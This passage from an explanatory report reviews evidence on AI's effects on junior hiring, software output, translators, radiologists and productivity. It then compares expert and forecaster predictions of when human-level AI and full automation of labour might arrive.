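|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| Remote work, education and interest rates | 8 |

The last estimate isn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of about 19 points for the exposed jobs to a small advantage. It is also unclear whether the comparison should adjust for education. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, a degree may be part of the reason a job is exposed, and adjusting for education would hide some of AI's effect.

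### The remote-work explanation

Remote work might have made young employees less attractive to employers because they need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this in *The Broken Ladder* with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

In separate analyses of AI and remote work, a large difference in exposure to either one (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. In an analysis that included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

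The two are hard to separate because they affect many of the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the rank correlation between the measures is 0.77. But the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, as the economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, on his blog Forked Lightning. So AI chatbots can't have started the decline, though they could have prolonged it.

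Pay data also give some support to the remote-work explanation. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

### Recent graduates and Danish workers

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment rate relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. The rate should have jumped if AI were keeping large numbers of recent graduates out of work. They used the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate,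 but there was still no significant increase.

Ekonomim's *Yapay zeka işe alımları vurdu mu?* reports a rate of 7.3% for graduates aged 22 to 25. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3% to 7.8% for earlier summers since 2022, so 7.3% is within that range. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of a link with remote work.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Danish surveys about chatbots to official data on pay and hours, which let them study people who use AI rather than people in jobs that AI might affect. Most employers in exposed occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. But earnings and recorded hours showed effects close to zero, for both workers and workplaces. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled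 out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release, including in early-career jobs.

One reason may be that the benefits were small. In the original surveys, users reported saving only about 3% of their working time. Employers also gave people new work, such as overseeing AI and integrating it with other systems, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

### How these findings could fit together

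Many of these results can be true at once because they measure different things. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. And if a firm hires fewer juniors, its existing staff can keep the same pay and hours.

The Danish limit of 2% also covers just the first two years after ChatGPT, when workers mostly used chatbots that answered questions. The American gap has widened since then, as agents improved. Danish employers might also respond differently from American ones, and payroll records from one company's clients may not represent the whole United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they found is smaller in national surveys.

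The pattern also varies from place to place. Rost and Stephany describe a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in occupations more exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. In the United States, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found fewer workers under 30 in exposed occupations but more graduates. Real hourly earnings rose by about 2.6% for the graduates and did not change measurably for the young workers. The results for graduates don't fit the popular idea that AI mainly threatens people with degrees.

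The disagreement about remote work is harder to resolve. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, most of the gap they had found remained. But they counted young employees, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires, so neither result refutes the other. Deming suggests that remote work may have made junior office work easier for AI to take over by splitting it into separate digital tasks. If so, both explanations would be partly right.

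It would help to follow firms that bring their staff back to the office but keep using AI. If they start hiring juniors again, remote work was probably the main obstacle, and if they don't, AI becomes a more likely explanation. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring in America, but nobody can yet say confidently by how much.

### Software: more code than finished products

We would expect large effects to appear first in software, because AI is good at programming and developers adopted it early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per developer within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review before adding it to the main version.

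The company nearly doubled its output in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI did not cause all of this increase, because other things at the company changed too. The main estimate of AI's effect is a 46% increase, based on comparing developers before and after they started using AI and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other methods put the average gain at about 14% to 18%, though they may understate an effect that grows with experience.

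The typical pull request grew larger, so the increase in output didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewing became harder to keep up with, as each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and automated reviews filled much of the gap. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code.

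The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This gap has at least three possible explanations.

Faster coding can leave a bottleneck in the rest of software development, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and fix whatever breaks. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as productive, while nothing else improved and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else was 0.5. A 36% share is quite plausible. The review queue at He and colleagues' company is direct evidence of such a bottleneck. AI adoption also raised output by 44% in newer collections of code but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

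One possible explanation is a lag, because teams take time to learn new tools and reorganise around them. Developers at the company produced only about 12% more when they started using AI, but roughly double their original output after nine months. New products also take time to attract users. If a lag is the main explanation, releases and downloads should catch up over the next few years.

Counts of pull requests and downloads are imperfect measures of software output. A pull request might fix a spelling mistake or add a valuable feature. Download counts leave out software that nobody downloads, such as a bank's internal software or a website's new checkout page. They can also miss improvements to an app that don't attract new users.

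The bottleneck seems the best explanation for the difference between code and releases, since it fits both the arithmetic and what happened to reviewers. It explains the downloads less well. If developers release 30% more apps, people don't get 30% more time to use them, so many of the new apps may only take users from old ones, even if the bottleneck is removed.

### Translators and radiologists

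Translation is a good example of narrow systems displacing people. Google Translate could do little except translate, but it did that well enough for many purposes. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American areas where its use grew at different rates. They estimated that without machine translation, employers would have created about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. That is a large number compared with the roughly 75,000 jobs for translators and interpreters in the United States.

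Language models seem to have made things worse for translators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research finding that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, but the survey is consistent with the fall in demand. These later losses are weaker evidence about the effects of narrow systems, because language models can do much more than translate.

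In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Narrow AI systems have become very good at finding particular problems in scans, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of them. Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but not about the direction.

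AI has saved some labour in radiology. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, it reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% without missing more cancers. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and perform procedures. In an older study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A 44% saving on that part would free about 16% of their time, which hospitals can easily use when demand for scans is growing.

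Liability also matters more in radiology than in translation, because a patient may die if a machine misses a tumour, and somebody has to be held responsible. A hospital also can't rely on a program that finds lung nodules to notice a broken rib, so a radiologist still has to look at the whole image. A system that could read any scan and write a reliable report might reduce employment much more than today's narrow programs do.

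### Output per hour

If AI were already causing a large economic shift, the shift should eventually appear in output per hour worked. US output per hour grew by about 2% a year between the end of 2019 and 2025, according to government figures. This was faster than the roughly 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but close to the average since 1947. AI might have helped recently, but it can't explain most of the improvement, because much of that improvement came before many firms used AI.

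Large gains in one occupation can also be hard to see in national figures, especially when they are spread over several years. Software developers make up about 1% of American workers. Suppose they earn twice the average wage, wages are two-thirds of national income, and every developer becomes 46% more productive. Total output would then rise by only about 0.6%, even if all the extra code were as valuable as the old code.

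National statistics can even move in the wrong direction. When a small exporter replaces a paid translator with a free program, its letters still get translated, but the payment disappears from measured spending. Measured output may therefore understate some of AI's benefits. But it would be hard for this to hide the kind of lasting jump in growth Hanson described, with the whole economy doubling within months.

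## What forecasters expect and how they reason

Figures on jobs and output show what machines have done so far. To predict what machines will do next, forecasters need some measure of how much they still have to improve. One of the oldest measures compares computers with animal brains.

### Animal brains as a yardstick

Hans Moravec compared computers to brains by the amount of computing each can do. In a 1998 paper he started with the retina, which detects edges and movement, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match it. The human brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Because smaller brains need proportionally less, Moravec could also estimate when an affordable computer would match an insect or a mouse. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had judged that laboratory computers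 roughly equalled the nervous systems of insects, and he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Brooks planned to follow the same progression from insects to people by building robots, starting with insect-like ones such as Genghis.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. A single high-end AI chip can now do more than 100 trillion operations per second, and neural networks improved enormously once computers were powerful enough to train large ones. Judging which animal a program's behaviour resembles is much harder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the 1990s, perhaps as a joke, that 1970s computers had reached about insect-level intelligence. Moravec thought the same of 1980s machines. In the late 2010s the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI systems were "somewhere in the range of insect abilities". Computers became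 vastly more powerful over those decades, so "insect-level" was probably often just a way of saying that machines were still fairly stupid.

In 2021 an intern at the funder Open Philanthropy tried a more careful comparison in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. If computing power is what matters, an image classifier that uses about as much of it as a bee's brain should learn about as well as a bee. The intern compared how well the two learn new categories of image from a few examples, and concluded that the results broadly supported the idea. One critic replied that somebody could have reached the same conclusion in the 1990s, because bees aren't very impressive at this kind of test.

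In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson objects to the whole exercise. He points out that computers passed the cockroach long ago, yet no machine can do everything a cockroach does. He compares a brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code, in which 100 lines take up most of the volume and the rest handle small, messy problems that are rare but matter a great deal when they arise. He would want to see an artificial bee survive in a hive, or at least in a simulated world with predators and parasites, and wouldn't be impressed by a machine that copied a bee's dance.

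Christiano's side could answer that most of those details are specific to being a bee, and an employer doesn't need a machine that can avoid bee parasites. But jobs have messy details too, such as the neighbour's blue bowl in a stranger's kitchen, and machines often fail at those.

The comparisons do support the modest claim that a machine with far less computing power than a brain is unlikely to match it. We can't use them to predict when a machine with enough computing power will match it, because somebody still has to find the right program, and training one can take far more computing than running it. The order of the ladder has also turned out to be wrong. Machines have reached research mathematics even though nobody has built a convincing artificial cockroach, so the lack of one doesn't show that human-level desk work is far away.

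### Hanson's fraction of the distance

Hanson has another method, which is to ask experts about progress they have seen themselves. In 2012 he described asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, and most of them had noticed no acceleration. If a fraction f of the distance took 20 years, then at the same speed the rest will take

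T = 20 × (1 − f) / f

That is 180 years if f is 10%, and 380 years if it is 5%.

A researcher who has spent decades on machine translation probably knows more about the field's past progress than about when AGI will arrive. But a forecast based on that progress depends heavily on the assumption of constant speed. If a field covered 7.5% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the rest would take about 250 years at the same speed, but only about 26 years if the speed doubled every five years from then on.

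The forecast has done badly since 2012. At the earlier rate of progress, AI should have covered another 3.5% to 7% of the distance to human-level ability in the following 14 years. So little progress is very hard to reconcile with what has happened in translation, image recognition, programming and mathematics, though the forecast looks less wrong for household robots.

Hanson didn't change his mind when language models appeared. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written soon after GPT-3 came out, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not arrive within thirty years. He had left graduate school in 1983 because of exciting AI demonstrations, and had seen similar excitement in every decade since. He also argued that far more income goes to people than to machines, and the least to AI, so the time to worry would be when AI's share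 became high.

That indicator might give very little warning. If AI earned 0.2% of world income and its share doubled every year, the share would still be under 2% after three years but over half after eight. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made predictions about 2025 were about right on AI's test scores but underestimated its revenue.

Hanson also argued in 2019 that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, which makes an early surprise unlikely. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this pattern in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and saw broad, continuous improvement rather than sudden jumps in a few areas. But the improvement was fast. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60%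 in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This projection covers only text-based tasks done at "minimally sufficient quality", but its timescale is much shorter than centuries.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run the largest survey of AI researchers four times. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, published in September 2026, the researchers collectively gave this a 50% chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one.

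AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, so they are older than they look. It invited almost 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

The 2042 date is also an estimate from fitted curves, not a year that half the researchers named. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each person gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers, then combines the curves. Some respondents get a list of years and supply the probabilities. If their probability for the last year is below 50%, the analyst has to extrapolate their 50% date from the curve.

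The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its definition of human-level AI excludes physical work but requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

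The panel's forecast may be too cautious. In spring 2026, the best time horizon at 80% reliability on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for Astra, its 50% horizon of one work week implies an 80% horizon of about five hours.

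Another criticism, made in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), is that the institute reported the answers to one question as probabilities, although the question asked what percentage of panellists would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid hasn't given a 23% chance of rapid progress.

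The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has much shorter timelines. In November 2026 its forecasters all expected a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

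The project's dates have moved a lot. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, had moved his median for the AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. A three-year change is a lot to base mainly on such an uncertain estimate of one company's progress.

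Forecasts of accelerating progress have failed before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in the 1900s to predict that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The AI Futures Project has far better data, but it must also assume that an acceleration will continue.

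To count as the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. In July 2026 the site's forecast for such a system was October 2032. A machine could pass all of these tests and still be unable to do most jobs.

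| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
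| Metaculus | One system passes four kinds of test | October 2032 |

Differences in definition explain only some of the spread in forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteers, many early in their AI careers, who used nearly the same definition as AI Impacts. Half of them expected such machines by 2030. People who volunteer to forecast AI may do so because they already expect these machines soon.

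In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. But 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that many researchers still doubt current methods, as most did in the AAAI's 2025 survey.

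### Every task, but not every job

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. For any year t, therefore,

P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

The researchers' answers have repeatedly implied the opposite:

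| Survey | Every task, 50% date | Every occupation, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has nearly halved but is still longer than most careers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain it.

Respondents may have been thinking about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* interprets the occupation date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A lag of 56 years wouldn't be absurd, since automatic telephone exchanges took even longer to replace AT&T's manual ones. But the definition covers machines that people *could* build, whether or not anybody uses them, and the task question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If adoption explains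 the gap, many experts must have ignored what they were asked.

The framing of the questions is a more likely explanation for the gap. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, note that people who were asked about occupations had to consider particular ones first. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon may be less confident about automation than someone who imagines "every task" in the abstract. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves.

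People may also doubt that a job is just the sum of its tasks. A machine might write letters, read charts and book appointments but fail as a doctor's receptionist because it doesn't notice that a patient in the waiting room is getting worse. Noticing this is also a task, but not one that people think of when they list tasks, so the experts may have left such things out when they thought about tasks and included them when they thought about jobs. This fits the results of tests on paid work, where agents often did the obvious parts but missed something that nobody had written down.

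If that is the main reason, the task date is probably too early, because "every task" includes the ones people forget. Hanson concludes more broadly that people neglect messy details when they think abstractly, and that we shouldn't believe researchers who say human-level AI is 50 years away when a slightly different question produces a much later date.

But thinking about concrete examples doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The 2023 survey also asked about particular achievements, and VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives 27 years as the forecast for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. If the proof stands and Alpoge's help doesn't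 disqualify it, that took three years. Mathematics is unusually easy for computers to check, so the forecasts for surgeons may not be equally wrong. Still, an error this large means that the inconsistency is a reason to distrust both dates, not just the earlier one.

### Growth if AI progress is fast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public separate questions about AI capability and American economic growth. When not told to assume anything about AI, the median person in every group expected output to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7% to 2% in standard forecasts.

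They then described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI systems working autonomously do years of research in months or days, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. A machine's ability counts only if the machine is as cheap and reliable as a person.

Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the decline, or around 10 million lost jobs. At 4% growth, output doubles in about 18 years, whereas Hanson expects it to double every few months once machines reach human level.

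The economists' figure is surprisingly low. Twenty years of growth at 3.5% a year instead of 1.7% would make output about 40% larger. In the simple bottleneck formula, making half of all tasks free more than doubles output, even when tasks are very poor substitutes for each other. The economists may expect machines to stay expensive or scarce, or firms and governments to adopt them very slowly. Karger and colleagues told all participants that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

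The economists gave this low figure although, on average, they saw a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes robotaxis that can drive anywhere people can. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within groups than between them. The experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

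Some researchers who study economic growth are much less sure that it will stay near historical rates. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues review, give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. An economist who expects 3.5% growth could agree with them about what the machines in the rapid scenario can do, but disagree about how quickly people would build enough machines or let them do the work.
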